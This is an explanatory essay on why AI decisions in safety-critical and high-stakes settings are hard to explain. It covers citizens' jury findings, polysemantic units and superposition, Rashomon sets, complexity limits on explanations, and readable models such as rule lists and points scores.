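# Explaining AI decisions in safety-critical systems, and why complex models make it hard

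## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The problem arose as early as the 1970s, when programmers built "expert systems" from handwritten rules that became too numerous for users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the revival of the subject to 2016. By then, engineers needed tools for looking inside neural networks, which are far more opaque than expert systems. Manufacturers also wanted to put AI into products that can kill people, and a new European data protection law had started a debate over whether people have a right to an explanation.

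Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as self-driving vehicles, medical devices and autonomous weapons. Much of the research on explaining AI decisions concerns a slightly different category, high-stakes decisions. Refusing a loan or ruling on parole physically injures nobody, but it can seriously affect a person's income or liberty. The two categories overlap, but people want different things from an explanation in each.

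### Models, features and training

Most of the AI systems at issue contain a machine-learning model. A model is a mathematical function: numbers go in, and a score or a category comes out. Suppose a hospital wants to pick out patients at risk of a stroke from two facts about them, age and blood pressure. These facts are the model's input features. A very simple model would be

score = a × age + b × blood pressure

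with an alert for anyone who scores above 50. The multipliers a and b are the model's parameters, and no doctor chooses them. A training program runs the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, measures how far off the scores are, adjusts the parameters to shrink the error, and repeats. This is supervised learning. Other kinds of training look for clusters in data that carry no known answers, or reward a program for good results as it acts by trial and error.

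Suppose training ends with the made-up values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Anyone can then see that the model adds half a point for each year of age and a fifth of a point for each unit of blood pressure.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast a simple model that predicts a health outcome from age, weight and gender with a deep learning system, which is a neural network with many layers. The deep learning system's prediction may depend on interactions among hundreds of variables, which nobody can hold in mind, including the engineers who built it. Such a model is a black box because of its complexity. A company can also make a simple model a black box by keeping it secret, but then the obstacle is legal or commercial, and disclosure would remove it.

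### The Royal Society's vocabulary

The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) is a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of science. Its steering group consisted of Alan Bundy, Jon Crowcroft, Zoubin Ghahramani, Nancy Reid and Adrian Weller, who between them covered automated reasoning, communications systems, machine learning and statistics. They also drew on a 2018 workshop with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The briefing predates ChatGPT by three years, and the Society has since archived its web page for the Royal Society's *Explainable AI*, with a notice that the content may not reflect the latest thinking or its own current position. It is still a useful place to begin, because it separates five words that people tend to run together:

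- *Interpretable*: people have some sense of how the technology works.
- *Explainable*: a wider range of users can understand why or how the system reached a conclusion.
- *Transparent*: people have some access to the data or the algorithm.
- *Justifiable*: someone understands the case in support of a particular outcome.
- *Contestable*: users have the information they need to argue against a decision.

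The Society concedes that usage is inconsistent. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) list seventeen terms in use, often without a definition. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

Some of the distinctions are useful, though. A company can be transparent without explaining anything if it publishes a million lines of code. Sokol and Flach make the point with decision trees, models that work through a branching series of questions. A small tree and an enormous one can be equally open to inspection, but a reader will understand only the small one. Justifiability concerns only the outcome, however the model reached it. A stroke alert is justifiable if the scan shows a clot, even if the model raised the alert because of a smudge in the corner of the image. The model's reason still matters a lot for safety, because the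 next patient's scan may not have the smudge.

Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can understand why or how a system reached an output, so it varies with the audience.

The Royal Society gives seven reasons for wanting AI decisions explained. An explanation can help people contest a decision, and some regard it as part of treating them with dignity. It can expose discrimination, and it can help a manufacturer prove that a product meets a legal standard. For a safety-critical system, the engineering reasons probably matter most. An engineer who can see why a self-driving car malfunctioned, even in a minor way, can fix the fault before it causes something worse. Developers can trace an odd output back to the data or to their own modelling choices. They can also judge whether a system will work in a new environment, or whether an attacker could make it fail by altering a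 few well-chosen data points. The last reason, giving users confidence, is popular but the weakest. The Society advises caution here, because a plausible explanation can raise confidence in a system that doesn't deserve it.

Methods for producing explanations fall into two broad families. In the first, designers restrict a model so that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output, as with the two-feature score above or a short list of if-then rules. In the second, they leave the black box as it is and examine it with a separate method, such as re-running it with some inputs changed or estimating how much each feature mattered. Explanations of the second kind are called post-hoc because they come after the fact.

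The right explanation method depends on the question. Someone who asks how the whole model works needs a readable model, or a readable approximation of the original. Someone who asks which parts of an image mattered needs a map of the influential regions, and someone who wants a different result next time needs to know what would have to change.

Some systems are partly explainable. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital built one to detect disease in retinal scans. One neural network marks features such as haemorrhages on a map of the eye, and a second uses the map to produce a diagnosis with a confidence percentage. Both networks are still hard to interpret, but a clinician can inspect the map and see whether a marked haemorrhage is really there.

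### One stroke alert, four audiences

A hospital system might read brain scans and flag a probable stroke. At least four people could reasonably want the system to be explainable, and they would want different things from an explanation.

The developer wants to know when the system fails, such as whether it misses strokes on scans from one make of scanner or in younger patients. The doctor has one patient and very little time, and needs to know which region of the scan set off the alert and how far to trust it. The regulator cares less about any single patient than about how the system handles data and whether it performs as the manufacturer claims. The patient may be unable to ask anything at the time, but weeks later she might want to know which factors led to her treatment, and if the system was wrong she will want grounds for a complaint.

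These differences reflect the distinction between global and local explanation. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local explanation describes how it reached one decision. In the two-feature model, a 90-year-old with a blood pressure of 190 scores 83, with 45 points from age and 38 from blood pressure. A 40-year-old with the same blood pressure scores 58, with 20 points from age and 38 from blood pressure. Both get an alert. The global explanation is the same for both patients because the model applies one rule to everyone, but the local explanations differ because age contributed more points for the older patient and blood pressure contributed more for the younger one.

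With a model this small, whoever has the global account can work out every local one with a pencil. With a deep learning model nobody can do that, so a hospital may end up with a local account of each alert and no global account at all. (Beaudouin and colleagues use "local" and "post hoc" as two names for one thing. That is best avoided, since the pencil sum is local and needs no separate method.)

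The Society's rule of thumb is that users mostly need local explanations and developers may need global ones, though a developer investigating a single strange error also wants a local one. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist and that she must step in. The engineer who investigates afterwards needs a detailed record of everything the car's subsystems did.

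Human psychology also makes AI decisions harder to explain. People tend to ask contrastive questions, so a doctor wants to know why the system suggested a stroke rather than a migraine. They pick out a few factors and ignore the rest. They also find causes more convincing than probabilities, which is awkward when they are asking about a statistical model.

### What two citizens' juries chose

The best-known British evidence on whether people affected by AI decisions want explanations comes from two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and deliberate for days before they vote. The juries sat in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, although the Society's briefing dates them to 2018. A patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned them with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The organisers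 selected each jury's 18 members to resemble the population of England.

The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution. In each case they picked one of three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, system B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none.

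The interim report, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019), describes the result in words ("most jurors") without vote shares. The counts appear in an article by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*:

| Scenario | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
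|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Job shortlisting | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Offender selection | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

In health, a large majority of jurors chose the same system. In criminal justice, the system with a full explanation got the most votes but not a majority. Still, 28 of the 36 jurors there gave up at least ten points of accuracy to get some explanation. The recruitment result is less reliable than it looks, because 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle system while Manchester's split evenly across all three.

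In the stroke case, the jurors wanted a fast, correct diagnosis and thought an explanation could come later. They also doubted that a patient could do much with one, since nobody can change the facts in a scan. In a group discussion about kidneys, one juror said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." An offender or a rejected applicant, however, can use an explanation to challenge the decision or to do better next time. Jurors also trusted the data less in those cases and wanted proof that the system wasn't biased. Nobody on either jury thought that every AI decision needs an explanation.

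Not everyone thinks that danger makes explanation more necessary. HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, reports that one juror thought an explanation inessential "where it is a matter of life or death". Beaudouin and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that inscrutable algorithms generally cannot be used in safety-critical applications.

Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The organisers told the jurors that system C was right 95% of the time, but a real hospital would have to find that out, and explanations might help it do so. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute admit that they left out information about robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when conditions change, and that their wording may have led jurors to picture themselves among the 95%. Some experts also reject the idea that people must choose between accuracy and explanation. The witnesses also differed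 between scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, they heard from people who would operate the system, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

Doctors' views may differ from patients'. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up accuracy for it.

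Larger surveys disagree on whether people value explanations over accuracy. Across seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and UK, Nussberger and colleagues found that people rate interpretability as important, and more so when the stakes are high. But when two of the studies, both with American participants, made people trade interpretability against accuracy, they favored accuracy. High stakes strengthened that preference somewhat, though the effect was very small in the study where each participant saw only one level of stakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that when 3,513 UK residents were given a similar trade-off in late 2024, about 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more.

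The wording probably explains much of this. The Ada Lovelace question was about automated decisions in general, not stroke, and its respondents, unlike the jurors, had not spent five days with expert witnesses. The Americans who were asked about the trade-off chose from a scale with a "completely accurate" machine at one end, which no manufacturer can offer. The jurors were the best informed of the three groups, but there were only 36 of them.

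### Three cautions, and the comparison with humans

The Society took the jury results seriously and does not hold that explanation is always the priority. Nobody needs an account of how a machine sorts the post, because mistakes do little harm and the system has a long record. Even where the consequences are serious, the Society reads the juries as suggesting that a black box may sometimes be acceptable if someone has verified that it is more accurate than the explainable alternatives. The briefing does not say how anyone would verify this.

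The Society's second caution is that explanations can mislead. A post-hoc method may imitate a model's outputs almost perfectly while relying on different features of the data, which gives the user a convincing but false account of how the model reached its decision. The briefing cites researchers who found that the reasons social media users received for seeing particular adverts were consistently misleading. People can also exploit honest explanations. If a tax authority reveals which features of a return arouse suspicion, evaders will change those features.

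Explanation alone cannot secure accountability. A person who knows exactly why a system turned her down still needs to be able to appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. The public seems to agree. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% of people said that a procedure for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, slightly more than the 61% who chose information about how the system had decided.

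One objection to demanding explanations of AI decisions is that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that it is therefore a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Psychologists whose work *The Psychologist* magazine reported go further than Zerilli and colleagues, and suggest that stricter standards for algorithms that outperform people could reduce social welfare. As the magazine points out, much depends on whether a given algorithm does outperform people.

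The Society replies that human decisions may be hard to explain, but that this doesn't mean AI should be held to the same standard. In medicine, justice and public services, human decisions are subject to other checks. Doctors confer and seek second opinions, courts hear appeals, and auditors check the records. Institutions built these safeguards over a long time, partly because individual judgement is opaque, and a newly installed AI system may have none of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and describe two kinds of situation that justify a higher bar for algorithms. Some of the industry participants whom the ICO consulted said human practice is a poor benchmark because people often give explanations that suit themselves.

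The reply works well for courts and benefits offices, but less well when a decision takes effect at once. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes substitutes for cases where nobody can explain the individual decision: published principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters that give reasons in plain language, and a predictable way to ask for a second look. A refused claimant can use all of these. A stroke patient could use the second look only if it came within minutes. In the case of the cyclist whom the car failed to recognise, the scrutiny has to happen either in testing before the car goes on sale or in the investigation after the crash.

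## Why complex models are hard to explain

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes three reasons a model can be a black box: it is secret, most people can't read code, or it is too complex to follow. Disclosure can end secrecy, and a hired expert can read the code for people who can't, but neither helps with complexity.

Disputes often mix these problems up. The Royal Society notes that American arguments over software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending focused on trade secrets. The Society also worries that in such tools a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, even after the developer has removed ethnicity from the data. If the software is a short table of points, publishing it lets anyone see how much the postcode counts, but if it is a large neural network, engineers would still have to work out how it uses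 the postcode.

### Eleven parameters or eleven thousand

Logistic regression is the standard simple model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With 10 inputs, it has 11 parameters (10 weights and the constant), which a doctor can go through one by one.

A small neural network for the same job might pass the 10 inputs through two layers of 100 units each and then to a single output. Every unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight of its own, adds a constant, and passes the total on, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The parameters add up quickly:

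- first layer: 100 × (10 + 1) = 1,100
- second layer: 100 × (100 + 1) = 10,100
- output: 100 + 1 = 101

That makes 11,301, and many networks in use have millions or billions.

Nobody can work out what a single weight in the network does by looking at it alone, and the network's size is not the only reason. A logistic regression with 11,300 inputs would be tedious to read, but each weight would still describe the effect of one input. In the network, a patient's blood pressure reaches the output by 10,000 routes, through any of 100 units in the first layer and then any of 100 in the second. A route carries a signal only if the units along it are above zero, which depends on the patient's other nine inputs.

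The network can also use combinations of inputs. Ten inputs make 1,013 combinations of two or more, 45 of them pairs. A logistic regression has a term for a combination only if its designer adds one. A network can learn to use any of them during training without anyone choosing it. It probably makes little use of most, but an engineer has no list of the ones that matter. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 combinations.

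Once inputs interact, "the effect of blood pressure" may not be a single number. The two-feature stroke score added points for age to points for blood pressure. Suppose another model multiplies them instead:

score = 0.005 × age × blood pressure

Each extra unit of blood pressure adds 0.2 points to the score of a 40-year-old and 0.45 to that of a 90-year-old. A 90-year-old with a blood pressure of 190 scores 85.5, and it's hard to say how much of that comes from her age. Setting either input to zero removes all 85.5 points, so each seems to account for the whole score. A method that divides the score between them needs a rule for such cases, perhaps an even split, and its answer depends on that rule as well as on the model.

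If a model's only interaction is between blood pressure and age, a person can still explain the effect of blood pressure by saying that it depends on age and drawing a graph. But when several dozen interactions overlap, the explanation becomes a long list of conditions.

### Units with several meanings

Training doesn't require each unit inside a network to stand for something a person could name, so an engineer may not be able to understand the network by finding out what each unit responds to. Burrell observed that a network for reading handwritten digits doesn't split the job into steps that make sense to people, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

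Some units match a recognisable feature of the data, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, suggests that such units are rare in large language models. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of code and people's names, depending on context.

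Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation they call superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. They tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, until all five were represented as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

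Packing features together causes errors. The five directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each of its two neighbours. The readings on the other two features are negative, and the network replaces them with zero. A single false reading of 0.31 is small enough to filter out, but if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their false readings add up to 0.62. This rarely happens when the features are rare. If each is present in one case in 20, independently of the others, a given pair coincides in one case in 400.

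For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as natural candidates for sharing space, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This is a little optimistic about safety, because training reduces the total error, so a rare sign of a dangerous disease could well end up sharing space unless the developers give it extra weight.

It is less certain how much of the mixing of meanings in real networks comes from superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, warns that finding a unit with several meanings does not prove superposition. The review also describes tools that extract features with clearer meanings than single units have, and network designs that keep features more accessible from the start.

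Labelling a network's units by watching what they respond to is risky. An engineer might see a unit respond to haemorrhages in 50 scans, label it a haemorrhage detector, and never find out what else activates it. The retinal system from DeepMind and Moorfields avoids part of this problem because its first network has to produce a map labelled with categories doctors already use.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

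A complete explanation of one model may not apply to another with the same accuracy, because the second might reach its decision differently. The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. The problem can arise even without a neural network. In Breiman's example, someone who wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from. Many of these may fit the data almost equally well, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter.

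Researchers now define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error any model achieves and ε is the margin, then f belongs to the set when

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

*VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring such sets, attributes their size to noise in the data and to data always being finite. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that predicting whether someone will reoffend is a noisy problem of this sort. Listing every good model is generally infeasible, although researchers have done it for some simple types, such as small decision trees. For neural networks, they train a sample of models and look at how much the models vary.

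Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied pools of 100 networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The networks in each pool had the same design and training data, and differed only in chance details of training, such as their random starting weights or the order in which they received the examples. On a set of clothing photographs, the networks were about 93% accurate, and their scores typically differed from the average by only 0.2 percentage points.

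The study distinguishes three things that earlier work often combined: how many good models there are, how often they decide the same case differently, and how often they reach the same decision on different evidence. These don't rise and fall together. Changing the starting weights often gave fewer good models than changing the order of the examples, yet those models disagreed about more individual cases. This is surprising because the measure of disagreement counts a case if any two models differ on it, so having more models should make disagreement more likely.

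Equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person, which makes any one decision hard to justify to that person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an applicant whom one lending model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. She may reasonably ask why the lender's choice of model should settle the matter. The lender can explain truthfully how its model reached the refusal and still have no good answer, which Black and colleagues have called a "crisis of justifiability". Such disagreements are most common in borderline cases and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

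Models can also make the same decision for different reasons. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 2,131 real driving scenes. The models had to identify which object, such as a pedestrian or another car, had caused the vehicle's action. The researchers trained 100 models built from decision trees, all with similar accuracy, and picked 32 neural networks that performed within 5% of the best one. They then used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to rank about 40 features of each scene by importance, and compared the rankings.

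On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical feature rankings), the tree-based models averaged 0.40 and the neural networks 0.14 on correct answers. On all answers, they averaged 0.32 and 0.07. Thirty-two random rankings would score about 0.03, so the networks hardly agreed on the full order. The models agreed more on the few most important features, which are the ones a driver or an investigator would probably ask about.

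Spieker and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity comes from the problem itself as well as the models, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They tested only two types of model and used a fairly generous margin for "equally good". They also can't tell whether two reasons are both sound. A car might rightly stop for a person on the crossing or for a ball rolling into the road, but it might also stop because of an accidental pattern in the training data. The attribution method could also add to the disagreement. Apicella and colleagues similarly warn that the different attributions in their results don't prove that the mechanisms differ.

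An investigator can still explain a crash, because the car was running one particular model and there is a fact about what that model did. The mistake is to assume that the explanation applies to every accurate model, or that it will still hold after an update. When a manufacturer retrains its software, the new version may be just as accurate but reach its decisions differently, and an explanation of the old version would then be of little use for understanding the new one. Having many good models to choose from can also be an advantage, because some may be simple enough to read.

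### How much a short explanation can cover

Better tools might ease the difficulties above, but some researchers have looked for limits that no tool could remove. The basic argument for such limits relies only on counting.

Suppose a stroke model uses five yes-or-no questions. There are 2^5 = 32 possible patients, and a decision rule has to assign each of them an alert or no alert. That allows 2^32 rules, or about 4.3 billion. Now suppose an explanation may be at most 20 bits long, a bit being one binary digit. The number of different messages of that length or shorter is

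1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151

Each message can describe only one rule, so at most about 2.1 million of the 4.3 billion rules, or 0.05%, have an explanation that short. A different notation could change which rules get the short messages, but it couldn't raise this limit.

With five yes-or-no questions, anyone could write out the rule as a table of all 32 possible patients. Each extra question doubles the size of the table. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits in ordinary computer text, which is enough for any rule on 14 questions (16,384 patients) but too little for almost every rule on 15 (32,768 patients). A medical scan contains far more information than 15 yes-or-no answers.

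In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) develops this into a general theory. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. The central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input. Otherwise the two would be the same function, and the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

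This is true almost by definition, and it guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input, which might never occur in practice. Rao also argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. The theorem supports this only if "negligible" means that the explanation is never wrong, as someone might mean in safety-critical work. For this reason, Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and considers the worst case the relevant measure where an explanation must hold for every possible input.

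Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also takes account of how good the model is. Earlier impossibility theorems, including one on feature attribution by Bilodeau and colleagues, covered only particular methods of explanation. Suzuki and Wang allow any method, but require the explanation to be completely faithful, so that someone could compute the model's behaviour from it as exactly as they liked. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

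model's error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The error is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, averaged over cases.

Suppose a model predicts well and has a short, complete explanation. Then the explanation, plus a few extra bits to pick the right output from the likely ones, is a short set of instructions for producing the right output. If the task is so complex that no such short instructions exist, a model that predicts well can't have a short, complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model can't perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful, and that complete faithfulness is usually the requirement to give up.

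For many systems in this field, however, the inequality rules out almost nothing. A program can always just print the answer, so a task can never be much more complex than its output is long, and a stroke detector's output is a single yes or no. The inequality matters mainly for systems that produce long outputs, such as text or images, and even for these, nobody can calculate how complex the task is. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that writing good text has no short recipe. Their reason is that no program did it well before large language models.

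### How hard it is to find a reason

Even a short explanation can take far too long to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measured this difficulty for several kinds of explanation of a single decision. One kind is a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the case that guarantees the output regardless of the other facts. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about the paper could have changed the result. A sufficient reason is more informative when it contains fewer facts.

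The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model, which just adds up points. For example, a made-up stroke checklist gives five points for a drooping face, three for a weak arm, and one each for headache and high blood pressure, and it raises an alert at five points. A patient with the first three signs scores nine. The drooping face is enough by itself, because the score would still be five if all the other answers were no. With more features, they can be ranked by how strongly each supports the alert, then added from the top until the alert would hold even in the worst case for the rest.

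In a neural network there may be no obvious worst case, since high blood pressure might push the score up for one patient and down for another. Suppose the network has 40 yes-or-no inputs and someone proposes that ten of them explain an alert. The other 30 can take about 1.07 billion combinations of values, and there may be no reliable shortcut for finding one that cancels the alert. That is the work of checking just one proposal, and there are about 850 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 40. A decision tree falls in between. Checking a proposal is quick, because one can follow every branch that is still open and see whether they all give the same answer, but there may be a huge number of proposals.

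Barceló and colleagues sorted these problems into the standard classes of computational difficulty. "Fast" in the table means the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the size of the model and the case. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for the other entries, though nobody has proved it.

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
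|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| If only some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |

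In the first three rows, the neural network is harder to explain than the linear model, which fits the common belief that simple models are easier to explain. The last row fits less well, because an exact count is as hard for a linear model as for a network. A good approximation, though, is fast to compute for the linear model but, on standard assumptions, not for the network. Whether linear models or decision trees are easier to explain depends on the question. Under some further assumptions, deeper networks are also harder to explain than shallow ones. For instance, networks with 36 layers are strictly harder than networks with six when the question is what would alter the output.

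Computing time is clearly only part of interpretability, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it is the right definition. A computer might find the smallest sufficient reason for a scan in a second, but that reason might be 300 scattered pixels. The results also concern the worst case, and explanations for a particular model may be much easier to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports smallest sufficient reasons for trees with between 591 and 1,652 end points, trained to recognise handwritten digits, although finding such reasons for trees in general is NP-complete.

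In the worst case, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is still hard when the reason only has to hold for cases close to the one at hand, such as patients with nearly the same readings. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that the problem stays in the same complexity class under this restriction.

Surprisingly, finding the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output can be easier for a whole model than for a single decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds this for both decision trees and neural networks. For the whole model, one can test the inputs one at a time and discard any that never affect the output. Each test is still hard for a neural network, but only one is needed per input. The result may not be very useful, since nearly every input to a large trained network probably affects the output in some case.

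### What the proofs leave open

The counting argument gives equal weight to all 4.3 billion rules on five questions. Most of these rules resemble a list of coin tosses, and may give an alert for one patient but not for another who differs in a single answer. Real diseases are more orderly, and training picks up regularities in the data, so a trained model could well be among the 0.05% of rules that have a short description. A network with 11,301 parameters might compute something close to a ten-line points table. Parameter counts can't settle this, because they reflect how the developers wrote the function down, not how complicated it is. Kolmogorov complexity would settle it, but no general method can compute it, and failing to find a short description is only weak evidence that none exists.

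The data may also be simpler than they look. A scan can have a million pixels, but real head scans fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Rao shows that, for reasonably smooth models, the length of an adequate explanation depends on the number of ways the data actually vary. Rao's example is data with 1,000 dimensions that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. An explanation that covers only realistic inputs can therefore be far shorter than one that covers every possible input, but it isn't guaranteed to hold if the hospital buys a new scanner and the images start to look different.

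A local explanation has to match the model only around one case. Rao proves that, for a given length, the average error of local explanations can't be greater than the worst-case error of the best global one. This result is about how accurate a short explanation can be, so it doesn't contradict the finding that local reasons can be harder to compute. A local explanation may be all a doctor needs for one patient, but a developer who wants to know which patients the system will miss could read a thousand of them without finding the relevant one.

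An approximate explanation may also be enough. A simple rule that agreed with a stroke model on 99% of scans would give a new doctor a good idea of how the model behaves. But in a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year, the rule would misdescribe the model on 200 of them, and the doctor could not tell from the rule which ones. If those were mostly unusual patients, the explanation would fail when the doctor most needed it. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. That advice is easy to follow for a system that recommends what to watch next, but the developers of a stroke detector would have to know which patients its mistakes put at risk before choosing what to explain.

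## Models simple enough to read, and what they cost in accuracy

These limits matter little if the model is short, because a person can then work through it without a separate explanation. Rule lists, points scores and additive models are three common kinds of interpretable model for data in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact.

### Rule lists and points scores

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

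1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down, but a program called CORELS found it in the data. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

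share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Older methods add one condition at a time and then prune, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would work just as well. CORELS finds the best possible list without checking every candidate, by proving that whole groups of candidates can't contain the best one. It took less than a minute on the Florida data, but problems of this type are computationally hard in the worst case. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that aim for the smallest models take much longer to train.

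A points score adds up small whole numbers. Doctors have drawn up hundreds of these by hand. A program called RiskSLIM produced the following one from data, to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
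| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts to a risk by the same curve that logistic regression uses:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%. Anyone can calculate the score on paper and see what it leaves out.

### One curve per input

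Points scores are crude with quantities. In the example above, someone's risk drops abruptly on their 40th birthday. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₘ(xₘ)

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, β₀ is a fixed starting value, and g converts the prediction y to a scale on which the curves' values can sensibly be added. If y is a probability, that scale is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of y / (1 − y). The designer can also add a few interaction terms, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which depend on two inputs.

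Suppose a stroke model starts at −4.0. A patient's age of 70 adds 1.6, her blood pressure of 180 adds 1.0, and the pair term for age and blood pressure adds 0.4. The total is −1.0, which converts to a probability of about 27%. The doctor can look up each added number on a graph, though the pair term needs a two-dimensional graph, like a contour map.

The most widely tested version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that allowing pair terms halved EBM's error in predicting demand for hire bikes, from 99.8 to 49.4, but made almost no difference on three yes-or-no tasks.

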